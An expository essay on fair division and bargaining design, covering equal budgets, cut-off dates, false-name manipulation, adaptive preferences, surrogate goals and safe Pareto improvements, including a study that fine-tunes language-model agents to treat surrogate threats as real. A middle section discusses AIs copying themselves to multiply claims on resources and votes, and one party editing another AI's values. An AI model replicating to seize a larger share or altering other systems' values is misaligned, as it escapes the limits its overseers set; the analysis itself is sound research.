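Both sides therefore have a reason to send tough delegates to the trading talks. If the delegates are too tough to agree, each side still keeps its slice, worth 0.5, whereas the parties dividing grain ended up with nothing. If a bargaining rule determines the trades from the utilities the parties declare, Kıbrıs suggests that a planner could let them declare only linear utilities. In equilibrium, two parties would then always reach a division that a market could have produced from their true values.

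With more than two parties, trade can also leave some of them envious. Suppose the herder, the forester and a second herder with the same tastes as the first each own a third of the meadow and a third of the wood. The forester swaps their third of the meadow for the first herder's third of the wood. The first herder now has land worth 0.5, while the second still has land worth 0.333 and would rather have the first one's share. If all three had equal budgets and faced the same prices, each herder would buy half the meadow, worth 0.375, and neither would envy the other.

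### Dworkin's auction

In the second part of *What Is Equality?*, Dworkin proposed equal budgets. He imagined castaways on a desert island who each receive the same number of clamshells, which nobody values for their own sake, and use them to bid for everything on the island. An auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells. The castaways can ask for the lots to be divided differently, and the auction ends when nobody wants it run again. The result passes what Dworkin called the envy test, because anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it.

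Identical bundles would pass the same test, but Pomona College's *Dworkin’s Auction* (2023), a set of lecture notes, explains why Dworkin found them unsatisfactory. Suppose the person dividing the island's resources traded them all for plovers' eggs and old claret, then divided those equally. Nobody would envy anyone else's share, but a castaway who hated both could fairly complain that the choice of goods favoured other people's tastes. In the auction, this castaway's bids would have helped determine which goods were available.

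An earlier version of the notes, Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2019), stresses that other people's bids set the value of a bundle. Dworkin measures the resources devoted to one person's life by what others give up. Louis therefore pays the full price of his claret from a budget equal to everyone else's. But if B comes to want X more, the price of X rises, and A, who also buys X, has less to spend on other things. Dworkin regarded the popularity of one's tastes as part of the background against which people make their choices, so he would not compensate A for the higher price.

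The castaways can bid without declaring their values. Thomson cites results showing that, among procedures that reach efficient and envy-free divisions, markets of this kind need the least communication. But a designer who wanted to check for envy afterwards would need to know people's tastes. Thomson offers a weaker test that doesn't require this, under which nobody may receive at least as much of every good as someone else and more of at least one. The division the second herder complained about would pass this test, since the first herder had more meadow but no wood.

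### The floor under equal budgets

B's change of values cost A everything it had gained from trade, and no change could have cost it more. Suppose *n* parties each have a budget of 1/*n*, and the prices of all the goods add up to 1. A slice containing 1/*n* of every good then costs exactly 1/*n*, whatever the individual prices are. Every party can afford that slice, so it buys something else only if it likes that at least as much. If party *i* buys the bundle $X_i$ and its values are additive,

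$$v_i(X_i) \ge v_i\big(\tfrac{1}{n}\text{ of everything}\big) = \frac{1}{n}$$

The University of Illinois lecture *Fair Division through Competitive Equilibrium* starts from the absence of envy instead. Party *i* can afford any party's bundle, so it values its own bundle at least as highly as each of the *n* bundles. The *n* bundles are worth a total of 1 to party *i*, so its own is worth at least 1/*n*.

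Rivals affect the prices, but both proofs work whatever the prices are. The floor therefore holds even if every rival changes its values at once, even in coordination, unlike the factor-of-2 limit on what a party can gain.

When a rival changes its values, a party can lose only what it has above the floor. A and B value the ten regions equally, so neither has gains from trade that the other could take. If B loses interest in the tenth region, every region still costs 0.1, and B buys five of the other nine. Maximising the sum of normalised satisfaction would have given B all nine.

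So a party that keeps its own values never does worse with an equal budget than with an equal slice. But this guarantee doesn't protect a party that changes its values. B lost by overshooting in the two-region market, and the herder and the forester both lost by copying each other's tastes. Someone who expects such mistakes may prefer equal slices with no trading.

The floor also depends on the parties' values and on the goods. Tomasik's agent values half of all matter only a quarter as much as all of it, so when two parties have equal budgets, it is guaranteed only a quarter of the total value. If some goods can't be divided, there may be no equal share to buy. And 1/*n* shrinks as parties are added, so the designer needs to decide who counts as a claimant.

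### Cut-off dates

Some designers may want entitlements to reflect the parties' tastes or numbers, and could try to prevent manipulation by using the tastes or numbers as they stood on a fixed date. If that date is in the future, the parties may rush to change them before it arrives. Suppose a government announces in January that it will divide the ten regions by normalised satisfaction, using the values A and B hold on 1 July. B can lose interest in the tenth region on 30 June, win nine regions, and recover its old values on 2 July.

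A has the same opportunity. If each drops a different region at the last moment, each wins the region the other dropped and they split the remaining eight, so both end up with five, as they would have without changing their values. But if A can't edit its values, or edits them a day early and B notices, A may be left with a single region.

Dividing a resource by number of members causes a similar rush to add members. Suppose two villages of 100 people each will split a pasture in proportion to their populations on census day. If each invites 50 cousins to move in before then, each still gets half of the pasture but has 150 people to support from it.

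A date that has already passed when the government announces it gives less scope for this, although some parties may have foreseen the division. Suppose a change of values would raise a party's share from 0.5 to 0.9, but with a loss of 0.1 by its original values. The government picks a random date from the previous ten years. A party that foresaw the division one year ahead has a 10 per cent chance of having changed in time, so it expects to gain 0.04, less than the 0.1 it loses by changing. One that foresaw it five years ahead expects to gain 0.2, which is more than it loses. Past dates therefore favour parties with foresight or inside information.

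They also require reliable records. An inspector might be able to examine an archived copy of an AI if nobody has tampered with it, but it is much harder to establish what a person's tastes were five years ago. A herder who has since come to love woodland would also receive land chosen for the old tastes. Equal budgets avoid the problem for tastes because they don't depend on them, but the designer still needs a date for deciding how many budgets to hand out.

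Forethought points out that when an agreement is due to expire, parties who expect to renegotiate soon may race for the strongest bargaining position, which could unravel the original deal. Forethought still sees some merit in limited terms. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 provided for a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories didn't know how valuable the continent's resources would be, and this provision may have made it easier for them to sign.

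### Agreeing before anyone knows who will be strong

A party that doesn't yet know whether it will be strong or weak has a reason to accept terms that would be tolerable either way. In Forethought's race between two great powers, the winner gets 10,000 units and the loser gets 1. If utility is logarithmic and the first power wins with probability *p*, racing is as good for that power as getting $10^{4p}$ units for sure, and as good for its rival as getting $10^{4(1-p)}$ for sure. The surplus from a deal is what remains of the 10,000 units after subtracting both amounts.

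| First power's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | 100 | 100 | 98.0% |
| **90%** | 3,981 | 2.5 | 60.2% |
| **95%** | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| **99%** | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

Both powers prefer an even split to a race when *p* is between about 8 and 92 per cent. Outside that range, a deal is still possible, but only on terms that favour the likely winner.

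Waiting reduces the surplus on average. Suppose *p* is 90 per cent today and will be either 81 or 99 per cent next year, with equal probability. The surplus is 6,016 units now and would be about 8,260 or 880 next year, an average of 4,570. The stronger side may still want to hold out, because its expected bargaining position improves with time. Forethought argues that the weaker side can offer it better terms for settling early, since delay would shrink the surplus they are dividing.

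However, uncertainty about strength doesn't remove the advantage of having the right values. At even odds, a delegate who cares equally about every unit considers the race worth 5,000.5 units, so it would refuse an even split. The rival would accept anything above 100, so the delegate might hold out for 9,000. A principal with the original values gains little from moving from 5,000 to 9,000 compared with what it would lose if the talks failed and the race went ahead. It should send this delegate only if the rival is at least 87 per cent likely to give way. The aversion to risk that makes an early deal attractive therefore also discourages a principal who judges by its original values from gambling on a tough delegate.

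Forethought compares early deals to the "veil of ignorance", the idea that people would choose fair rules if they didn't know their own place in society. The veil is only partial here, because the powers may not know who will win, but they know what they want and could still press for terms that suit their tastes. It would help if early deals settled who owns the resources and left their use for later, which is one of the safeguards Forethought proposes.

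It is unclear whether such a deal would hold once one side discovered that it could take everything. Forethought suggests that the powers could grow at the same pace, so that neither could win by a single betrayal, or jointly build an AI-controlled force to enforce the terms. Forethought is more hopeful than not, but considers the mechanisms untested.

People may also sign away equal claims before they understand them. Forethought imagines the United States giving every citizen the same number of tradable "star credits", and recalls that Russia distributed vouchers for shares of the national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. Equal budgets guarantee everyone a minimum, but this doesn't protect people who misjudge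 what their claim is worth. Forethought suggests letting people stake only a limited part of their future claim, perhaps 10 per cent.

### Need

The main objection to ignoring values is that this also ignores need. Suppose each castaway has 100 clamshells, and one who can't walk has to spend 60 on a wheelchair. Her budget is equal to everyone else's, but she has only 40 shells left for everything other people want.

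Dworkin replied by asking how much insurance people with equal budgets would have bought if they had all faced the same risk of disability. Suppose two castaways in a hundred can't walk, and the average person would have bought 60 shells of cover. The fair premium is 1.2 shells, which raises 120 shells from the hundred castaways, enough for both wheelchairs. The payout depends on what people in general would have chosen, so a castaway can't increase it by coming to want a wheelchair more.

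But the 2023 notes from Pomona College include the objection that hypothetical insurance may pay too little. Someone who expects a severe illness to leave her unable to enjoy much might sensibly prefer to spend her shells while she is healthy, and so buy little cover. Her medical needs could far exceed that cover. Fleurbaey, in *Egalitarianism, option luck*, also considers Dworkin's insurance scheme highly problematic.

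Another reply is to keep the market and give people with greater needs larger budgets. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* shows that raising a disadvantaged group's budget keeps the division efficient and, after adjusting for the difference in budgets, free of envy. The proof of the floor still holds, because a party with 60 per cent of the total budget can always afford 60 per cent of everything. In the shared well example, giving 60 per cent of the budget to the household that needs drinking water would raise its floor to 0.6 and lower the other household's to 0.4.

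Giving larger budgets to people who feel their needs more strongly would again allow manipulation. Some philosophers would also object to comparing the strength of people's feelings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice* sets aside theories that compare one person's wellbeing with another's, on the ground that a liberal society has no basis for doing so. A designer can count the litres a household must drink without comparing wellbeing. Some needs, such as relief from pain, are harder to measure from the outside, so the designer must either trust people's reports or risk giving too little to someone in real distress.

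## Claimants who multiply their representatives

Equal budgets protect a party when its rivals' values change, but not when the number of rivals grows. Tsuruta, Oka and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness and False-Name Manipulations in Randomized Cake Cutting*, describe a research institute that divides a computer's time from 9am to 5pm among the groups that apply. Suppose two groups face the same deadline and would get four hours each. One of them asks three colleagues, whose own groups have no deadline, to apply and hand over whatever time they get. That group then gets 6.4 of the eight hours, and its rival gets 1.6.

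Under any rule that divides hours, land or budgets equally among claimants, a party can increase its share by adding claimants. If it appears as *x* claimants against *y* others, it gets *x*/(*x* + *y*) of the total. Nobody has to lie about their values, because the extra claimants could be delegates who sincerely want the computer. Computer scientists call such extra identities false names or Sybils.

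### One name or several

Tsuruta and colleagues call a rule false-name-proof if no party can do better than by reporting its true values under a single name. Let *S* be the set of extra names a party might register, and $v'_S$ the values it reports under them. The condition is

$$v_i\big(M_i(v_i, v_{-i})\big) \ge \sum_{j \in \{i\} \cup S} v_i\big(M_j(v'_i, v_{-i}, v'_S)\big)$$

The right side adds up what all the party's names receive, measured by the party's true values. If *S* is empty, this is the condition for truthfulness, so every false-name-proof rule is also truthful. The reverse doesn't hold, since drawing lots for equally valued slices is truthful, but a party that holds two of three tickets can expect two thirds of the cake.

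Mazorra Roig and Della Penna (2023), in *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms*, use a narrower standard that concerns only the number of names a participant uses. A rule can meet this standard without being truthful. For example, first-price auctions aren't truthful, but placing a second bid under another name doesn't help because, ties aside, only the highest bid wins.

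No false-name-proof rule can be proportional. A proportional rule must give two parties with identical values exactly half each, and three such parties exactly a third each. So one of two identical parties can raise its share from 1/2 to 2/3 by adding a false name with the same values. Tsuruta and colleagues use almost the same argument to show that a false-name-proof rule can't be both envy-free and efficient.

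### Cutting shares in half

Their own rule, which is for parties with all-or-nothing tastes, gives up efficiency. If *k* claimants want the same part of the cake, the rule cuts that part into $2^{k-1}$ equal pieces, gives each claimant one at random, and throws the rest away. In their example, A wants the whole cake, B wants the stretches from 0.3 to 0.6 and from 0.7 to 1, and C wants everything from 0.2 to 1.

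| Stretch | A gets | B gets | C gets | Thrown away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0 to 0.2** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **0.2 to 0.3** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **0.3 to 0.6** | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| **0.6 to 0.7** | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| **0.7 to 1** | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| **Total** | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If C adds a false name with the same tastes, the stretches it shared only with A now have three claimants. Each gets a quarter, so C's two names together get half, as C did before. Where all three parties compete, C's two names get an eighth each, which again adds up to C's original share. A third name would leave C worse off, with three eighths of the stretches it shares only with A instead of half.

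The second name doesn't benefit C, but it halves what A and B get from every stretch that C also wants. A spiteful party could therefore harm its rivals for free, though even a tiny registration fee would change that.

The rule assigns pieces at random because a party could gain by lying if the order were fixed, as happened under the rule that always gave party 1 the left half of each stretch.

Throwing away contested cake becomes very wasteful as claimants are added. When *n* claimants each want the whole cake, together they receive only $n/2^{n-1}$ of it under the rule.

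| Claimants | Each gets | Thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 1/2 | 0% |
| **3** | 1/4 | 25% |
| **4** | 1/8 | 50% |
| **5** | 1/16 | 69% |
| **10** | 1/512 | 98% |

Tsuruta and colleagues proved that no rule that is both false-name-proof and envy-free can guarantee to hand out more. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna reach the same limit without requiring envy-freeness, for truthful rules that treat all names alike. Suppose *n* claimants have identical values and each expects a share worth *β*(*n*). One of them could add a name and collect two shares out of *n* + 1, so a rule that resists this must satisfy

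$$2\beta(n+1) \le \beta(n)$$

A lone claimant gets at most 1. Two claimants therefore get at most 1/2 each, three get at most 1/4 each, and *n* get at most $1/2^{n-1}$ each, or $n/2^{n-1}$ in total.

They also found a rule that reaches this limit for graded tastes. It adds a biased coin toss to Mossel and Tamuz's lottery over *n* equally valued slices. With probability $n/2^{n-1}$ the claimants keep their slices, and otherwise nobody gets anything. A party that uses *k* names against *y* others expects

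$$\frac{k}{2^{\,y+k-1}}$$

which is the same for one name as for two and falls after that. But this rule wastes cake even when nobody is competing. If ten parties each want a different tenth of the cake, it gives each an expected 1/512 of what it wants, whereas the rule of Tsuruta and colleagues gives each party everything it wants.

Much of this waste is avoidable if a party can collect under only one name, for example because users of the shared computer must show up in person. The rule can then split each contested part evenly among those who want it, without wasting any. A false name only reduces the party's own share. But this doesn't stop the three colleagues, who are real people and can collect their own hours before handing them over.

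### Copies that are real

An AI can create new claimants by copying itself, rather than by inventing false names or enlisting colleagues. A thousand copies running on separate machines may be a thousand minds that each want a share, and an identity check would find nothing wrong with them.

Whether a claimant gains by copying itself depends on what it wants. Suppose one of two claimants makes three copies of itself, and each of the five minds gets a fifth. If the original cares only about its own comfort, its share falls from 1/2 to 1/5, but if it wants forests to exist, no matter who plants them, the share devoted to its goal rises from 1/2 to 4/5. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) point out in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* that copying an AI whose goals don't refer to itself produces a population with identical motives. Such AIs have the most to gain from a rule that gives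 every mind an equal share.

Copies can help the original even if they compete with each other. In the earlier example, two firms each made a product for 1/2 per unit and earned 1/36. If the first firm splits into two independent firms, each of the three produces 1/8 and earns 1/64. The first firm's two halves together earn 1/32, the same amount the firm could earn by giving its learning agent a false cost. Using two false names under a single owner would gain nothing, because the owner would choose the same total output as before. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna calculate that in a market like this with ten rivals, a firm does best by splitting into 11 independent firms.

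False-name-proof rules remove the incentive to copy oneself for a larger share, but they work badly if a claimant makes real copies for some other reason. If one of two claimants made nine copies of itself, each of the 11 minds would get 1/1024 of a resource they all wanted, and about 99 per cent of it would go to waste.

### Minds that reproduce at will

Shulman and Bostrom consider what rapid copying would do to a universal basic income. If digital minds had as strong a claim to it as humans, their growing numbers could soon exhaust the budget. An equal payment would shrink towards what a digital mind needs to survive, which may be far too little for a human. They conclude that a society would have to favour humans over minds of at least equal moral status, restrict how fast digital minds reproduce, or do some of both.

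To test whether such restrictions on digital minds are fair, Shulman and Bostrom ask what people would accept for themselves. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, societies would probably limit how many babies people made. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or hand out a fixed number of permits. If people could duplicate themselves, the law might make them share their vote with their duplicates. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if these rules would be acceptable for humans with such powers, similar rules may be acceptable for digital minds.

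In their later paper, they state the choice about voting more bluntly, though they offer all the paper's propositions tentatively. Once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a democracy must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. They also suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally made copies to reduce the incentive to make them, even though these copies have the same moral status as other minds.

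A commenter in the online discussion *ideas wanted democracy in an em world* doubts that such limits would work well. An "em" is a software emulation of a human brain. The commenter argues that if every copy had a vote, governments would restrict legal copying, but anyone rich enough to run copies would still want them. The commenter expects either a huge majority of unlicensed copies without votes or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally represses.

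### What a designer can do

The table compares five rules for a case where two parties want the same resource and one registers as four claimants. All figures are percentages of the whole resource, after any fees.

| Rule | Party's total with one name | Party's total with four names | Rival's share when the party uses four |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Equal shares per head** | 50 | 80 | 20 |
| **Equal shares, with a fee of 1/6 per name** | 33 | 13 | 3 |
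| **Contested parts cut into $2^{k-1}$ pieces** | 50 | 25 | 6 |
| **Shares in proportion to stake, with equal stakes** | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| **One claim per founder** | 50 | 50 | 50 |

A fee has to be large to stop two parties from adding false names. A second name raises a party's share from 1/2 to 2/3, so the fee for each name must be at least a sixth of the resource. The designer can't waive the fee for a party's first name, because a party could present each false name as the first name of a different party.

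Small fees can do more harm than good. In an example from Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, a party and three others register names, and a reward of 10 is divided equally among the names. Each name costs 0.1. If the others use one name each, the party keeps 2.4 with one name, 3.8 with two, and at most about 6.8, with 14. But if all four parties respond to each other, they register about 19 names each and keep only about 0.6. Halving the fee would lead them to register twice as many names and spend the same amount on fees.

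In general, *n* parties competing in this way together keep about 1/*n* of the reward. With seven or more parties, this is more than the $n/2^{n-1}$ that the most generous false-name-proof rule can guarantee. The fees may also be useful to someone else, whereas discarded cake is not.

Dividing the resource in proportion to stake, such as money that each party locks away, avoids this waste. A party with 30 of the 40 units staked gets three quarters of the resource whether it uses one name or 30, because splitting a stake doesn't increase it. But this method favours parties that are already rich or can borrow.

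Attaching claims to founders, the parties who existed when the division was set up, applies the idea of sharing a vote with one's duplicates to resources. If two founders have half the resource each and one makes three copies, the four minds on its side get an eighth each. Copying no longer takes anything from the other founder, but the copies may have too little to live on. A bond would help by limiting copies to the number their founder can support. If each mind needs the power from one acre of solar panels, a founder with 50 acres could support at most 49 copies besides itself.

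This rule treats two otherwise identical minds differently because of how they came into existence. Bostrom and Shulman hold that such minds have the same moral status but allow unequal treatment for strong practical reasons. The designer also needs reliable records of who made whom and a founding date that nobody can anticipate.

Without such records, a designer might merge claimants that have the same values and give each group one share. But it isn't obvious which claimants to group together. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which concerns legal liability for AI agents, considers whether to count model types, running instances or sets of aligned goals. It proposes counting coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, but acknowledges that observers would have to infer these from behaviour, because nobody can yet read them reliably from a model's code. Systems built by different companies can also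 work together, so grouping by model could miss a team with a single goal.

Even if the designer could read everyone's values perfectly, merging claimants with identical values would reward small changes to those values. A party that values ten regions equally could make ten copies that each care slightly more about a different region. The rule would count them as ten claimants, although nearly everything they won would still serve the original goal. If the designer also merged claimants with similar values, the copies could differ just enough to avoid being merged, and unrelated parties with similar values would have to share a single claim.

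A party can also exploit merging by copying its rival. Suppose the herder and the forester have equal budgets, and the forester registers a delegate who sincerely holds the herder's values. The rule merges the delegate with the herder and splits the herder's budget between them. They each buy half the meadow, and the forester buys the wood. If the delegate then gives its half to the forester, the forester's total rises from 0.75 to 0.875, and the herder's falls from 0.75 to 0.375.

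## Changing values toward what no one else wants

A forester who sends a delegate with the herder's values gains at the herder's expense. A party can instead come to want something that nobody else wants. Suppose A and B both want only region X and each get half, until B comes to want only region Y. A can then have all of X and B all of Y, but by its original values B has lost everything, like the herder who came to care only about the wood.

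Measured by the values the parties hold at the time, total satisfaction has doubled from 1 to 2. By their original values, it is still 1, and B has given its half to A. B therefore has no reason to make the change, but no reason to regret it once made.

### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable, and argued that satisfying people's wants is a poor test of a just society if a lack of options shaped those wants. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum raised the related worry that people who have learned to want little after long poverty or oppression may seem well off if judged by their current wants.

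Elster objected less to people who deliberately learn to like what they have. He thought that deliberate change tends to raise the value of the available options, while the fox's kind of adaptation lowers the value of the unavailable ones. This difference affects what someone who judges a division later can detect. Suppose B first values X at 10 and Y at 0. If B learns to value Y at 15 and still values X at 10, an inspector can see that B would like its half of X back. If B instead comes to value X at 0, the inspector can't tell from B's current values that it lost anything.

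A gains half of region X when B stops wanting it, so A has a reason to change what B wants, either by persuasion or, if A maintains B's software, by editing B. Under a rule that adds up current satisfaction, A would then get all of X. To object to this result, a designer would need a record of what B used to want and who changed it.

A can't profitably compensate B out of X. By the original values, each piece A returns is worth as much to A as to B, so B is fully compensated only if A returns the entire half. If B had cared a little about Y from the start, they could have traded without changing anyone's values. More generally, if the parties would reach an efficient deal anyway, no change of values can make one of them better off by its original values without making another worse off.

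### When the alternative is a fight

Mistrust can prevent two parties from agreeing to divide a resource. Suppose A and B have equal chances of winning a fight over X, and a fight destroys 30 per cent of it. Each then expects 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 of X from fighting, so both would prefer an even split. But suppose a party that makes an agreement and then attacks by surprise wins 80 per cent of the time, with the same damage. A surprise attack is then worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. A split can't give both parties 0.56, so under any split at least one of them would do better to attack.

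Suppose B comes to dislike breaking agreements so much that it would not break one for a gain of 0.16. The parties can then settle on 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. A has no reason to attack, because 0.6 is more than 0.56, and B no longer wants to. Both get more than 0.35 by their original values, provided B still devotes more than 87.5 per cent of its share to its original goal.

B gets the smaller share because A, whose values haven't changed, needs at least 0.56 to stay peaceful. If both parties came to dislike breaking agreements, they could split X evenly. But if B came to hate all fighting and would no longer defend itself, A could offer it almost nothing. A change in values helps only if A can see it and trust it to last.

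### Shifting preferences instead of prices

In the fight over X, only B's values changed, but a new fashion or social norm can shift everyone's values at once. Rubinstein and Wolinsky (2021), in *Biased preferences equilibrium*, describe economies in which such shifts, rather than prices, balance supply and demand. Each person's options are fixed. A common factor multiplies how much everyone values one good relative to another, and it adjusts until people's choices add up to what is available.

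For example, suppose two farmers may swap meadow for wood only acre for acre. An acre of meadow is worth 0.8 acres of wood to the first farmer and 0.5 to the second. Both want to give up meadow for wood, so they can't trade. Then meadows come into fashion, and both farmers value them twice as much. The first now prefers meadow to wood, the second is indifferent, and the first swaps all their wood for meadow.

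| | First farmer | Second farmer |
|---|---|---|
| **Land before the swap** | 4 acres of meadow, 4 of wood | 6 acres of meadow, 6 of wood |
| **Land after the swap** | 8 acres of meadow | 2 acres of meadow, 10 of wood |
| **Change in worth by original values** | from 7.2 to 6.4 | from 9 to 11 |
| **Change in worth by new values** | from 10.4 to 12.8 | 12 before and after |

The first farmer swaps willingly but loses by the original values. Rubinstein and Wolinsky proved that the outcome in this kind of economy is always efficient by the original values, but it can leave someone worse off than before trading. A market with flexible prices and fixed values would leave no one worse off, since people could keep what they had. The second farmer gains the equivalent of two acres of wood, and so has a reason to make meadows fashionable.

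The same method can allocate houses, or regions that nobody can split. In the two-region example, A values X four times as much as Y, and B values X 1.5 times as much as Y. If Y becomes twice as valuable to everyone, B prefers Y and A still prefers X. Any factor between 1.5 and 4 has the same effect. Rubinstein and Wolinsky show that suitable factors exist for any number of people and houses, as long as everyone places some value on every house. If neither party valued Y at all, no factor would help, because Y's value would stay at zero.

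Their last example is a public fund that people feel pride in giving to and shame in taking from. The strength of these feelings adjusts until gifts equal withdrawals. The poorest people then rise to a common minimum, the richest fall to a common maximum, and those in between keep what they have. If pride and shame carry equal weight, everyone ends up with the same amount.

Rubinstein calls the model a conceptual exercise. He doesn't claim that societies work this way, or that they should leave economic conflicts to resolve themselves through changes in what people want. The efficiency results also depend on the form of the shift in values, and other forms can produce waste.

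### Giving threats a harmless target

A party may also benefit from coming to care about something worthless. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Bob might threaten to kill Alice unless she gives him money. Alice therefore changes her values so that she strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across to exist. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead. Alice may still pay him, but if she refuses and he carries out the threat, she stays alive. Baumann calls the new aim a surrogate goal.

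Suppose Alice loses 10 when Bob carries out a threat, and she refuses one threat in five. She then loses an average of 2 per threat, on top of what she hands over. With a surrogate goal, she still hands over as much, but by her original values she no longer loses the 2. By her new values, she suffers as much from a sphere as she used to from an attack. She is therefore better off only by her original values, whereas the fox was better off only by its new ones.

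The surrogate goal mustn't distract Alice from her other goals, so Baumann suggests a goal concerning an object that almost never occurs naturally, or a goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. It also has to be separate from what she originally cared about. If her surrogate goal were to prevent murder, Bob could threaten both it and her original goals with a single death threat.

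Bob must believe that Alice has changed. After changing, she has a reason to hide it, because anyone who learns about the spheres can threaten her with one. Baumann therefore thinks it is easier to announce the change before making it. Alice must also resist the temptation to protect herself from spheres by adopting another surrogate goal.

Ideally, threats against the surrogate goal should be exactly as attractive to Bob as threats against Alice's life. If they are more attractive, she will face more of them, and if they are less attractive, Bob may punish her for the change by harming something she originally cared about. This balance is hard to maintain because the price of platinum may change and, as Baumann notes in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, the parties rarely know exactly how attractive each threat is. If Alice's relatives each adopt a different surrogate goal, Bob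 may also go back to threatening her life, because that frightens the whole family at once.

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to give language models a surrogate goal. If a rival threatened to burn $100 of its own money, the researchers wanted the agent to respond as it would to a threat to spend $100 on advertisements attacking the agent's principal. They tested this in 101 scenarios.

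Fine-tuning the model (training it further on examples) and splitting the task into three steps both worked much better than instructing it. In the three-step method, one prompt detects a surrogate threat, a second translates it into an ordinary one, and a third asks for a response to the translation. The model sees only the translation when it responds, so it can't refuse more often on the grounds that the surrogate threat is harmless. This method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour. However, the fine-tuning experiments used GPT-3.5, an old model, and the agents could only give in or refuse, whereas real negotiations allow many more responses.

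### Improvements that need no forecast

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to delegates' instructions that can't leave any principal worse off. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two countries send delegates to settle who gets a desert that contains oil. By default, both countries raise armies and go to war if both delegates demand the desert. The countries could instead agree to raise no armies and instruct their delegates to act as if both demanding the desert would still lead to war.

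| | Countries' payoffs with armies | Delegates' payoffs without armies | Countries' payoffs without armies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand the desert** | −3 each | −3 each | 1 each |
| **Only one demands it** | 2 for that country, 0 for the other | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| **Neither demands it** | 1 each | 1 each | 1 each |

The delegates face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. In one equilibrium, each demands the desert a quarter of the time, and each country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. But the countries don't have to predict how often their delegates will clash, because no outcome has become worse for either country.

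The delegates' dislike of a clash has to be real. If they knew that clashes were harmless and cared only about their countries' payoffs, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2.

The agreement also has to bind both countries, since a country that secretly kept its army would get 5 and its unarmed rival would get −5. Each country can therefore make its instruction conditional on the other giving a matching one. The guarantee also assumes that delegates ignore any option that is worse than another option whatever the rival does, and that they play two games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption may fail if the labels on outcomes affect how delegates play. A delegate may be bolder when failure means an awkward meeting between leaders than when it means a war,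 even if both carry the same penalty.

The advantage over an agreed split is clearest when the parties disagree about their chances of winning. If A and B each believe they have a 90% chance of winning a fight over X, each expects 0.63 from fighting, and no split can satisfy both. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, suggests a simulated war. The parties bargain as they otherwise would, and if they fail to agree, they honour the result of the simulation. Because the simulation destroys nothing, each now expects 0.9, so both can accept the arrangement even though they can't both be right about their chances.

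Two programs can also bargain as usual and switch to a better outcome if their demands are incompatible. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) calls this renegotiation. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, one version leaves each party at least as well off as if it had fully conceded to the other's demand. If both demand 60 per cent, for example, each gets at least 40.

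Parties can still disagree about which safe improvement to adopt. In the desert example, another safe improvement might let one country annex the desert peacefully whenever both delegates demanded it. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* suggests that a country could accept any safe improvement its rival proposes, as long as the proposal can't be safely improved further. The country would usually still benefit from avoiding the war.

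A designer who chooses the rules can apply the same test. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) shows that the designer can sometimes tell that one set of rules will produce a better outcome than another without predicting which equilibrium the parties will reach under either.

### Paying for peace without rewarding hostility

A hostile party may want a larger share in return for becoming peaceful. Suppose ten parties share a resource, and one of them is likely to start a fight that would destroy 30 per cent of it. That party would give up its taste for fighting in return for an extra 5 per cent. The trade seems good for everyone, but if the designer offers 5 per cent to anyone who gives up such a taste, the other nine have a reason to acquire one first. Checking their values wouldn't exclude them, because they would really have the taste. If all ten receive the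 extra 5 per cent, their shares end up unchanged, but a fight may break out before then.

Paying every peaceful party the same amount removes this incentive, but the hostile party then gets only its tenth and may prefer to fight. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a fixed payment for peace has to match what the other side would otherwise have done. But the more closely the payment follows a party's hostility, the more reason parties have to become hostile. If reliable records exist, a designer could base the payment on the values each party held before anyone expected the scheme. The designer could also pay in instalments, so that a party that changes back loses the rest.

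Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid estimating hostility by attaching payments to the outcome of a symbolic game, which the players play on paper before they act. In their example of a real game, two players each choose whether to dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The second player could also concede, which would give the first player 8 and the second nothing, but the second player would always do better by swerving.

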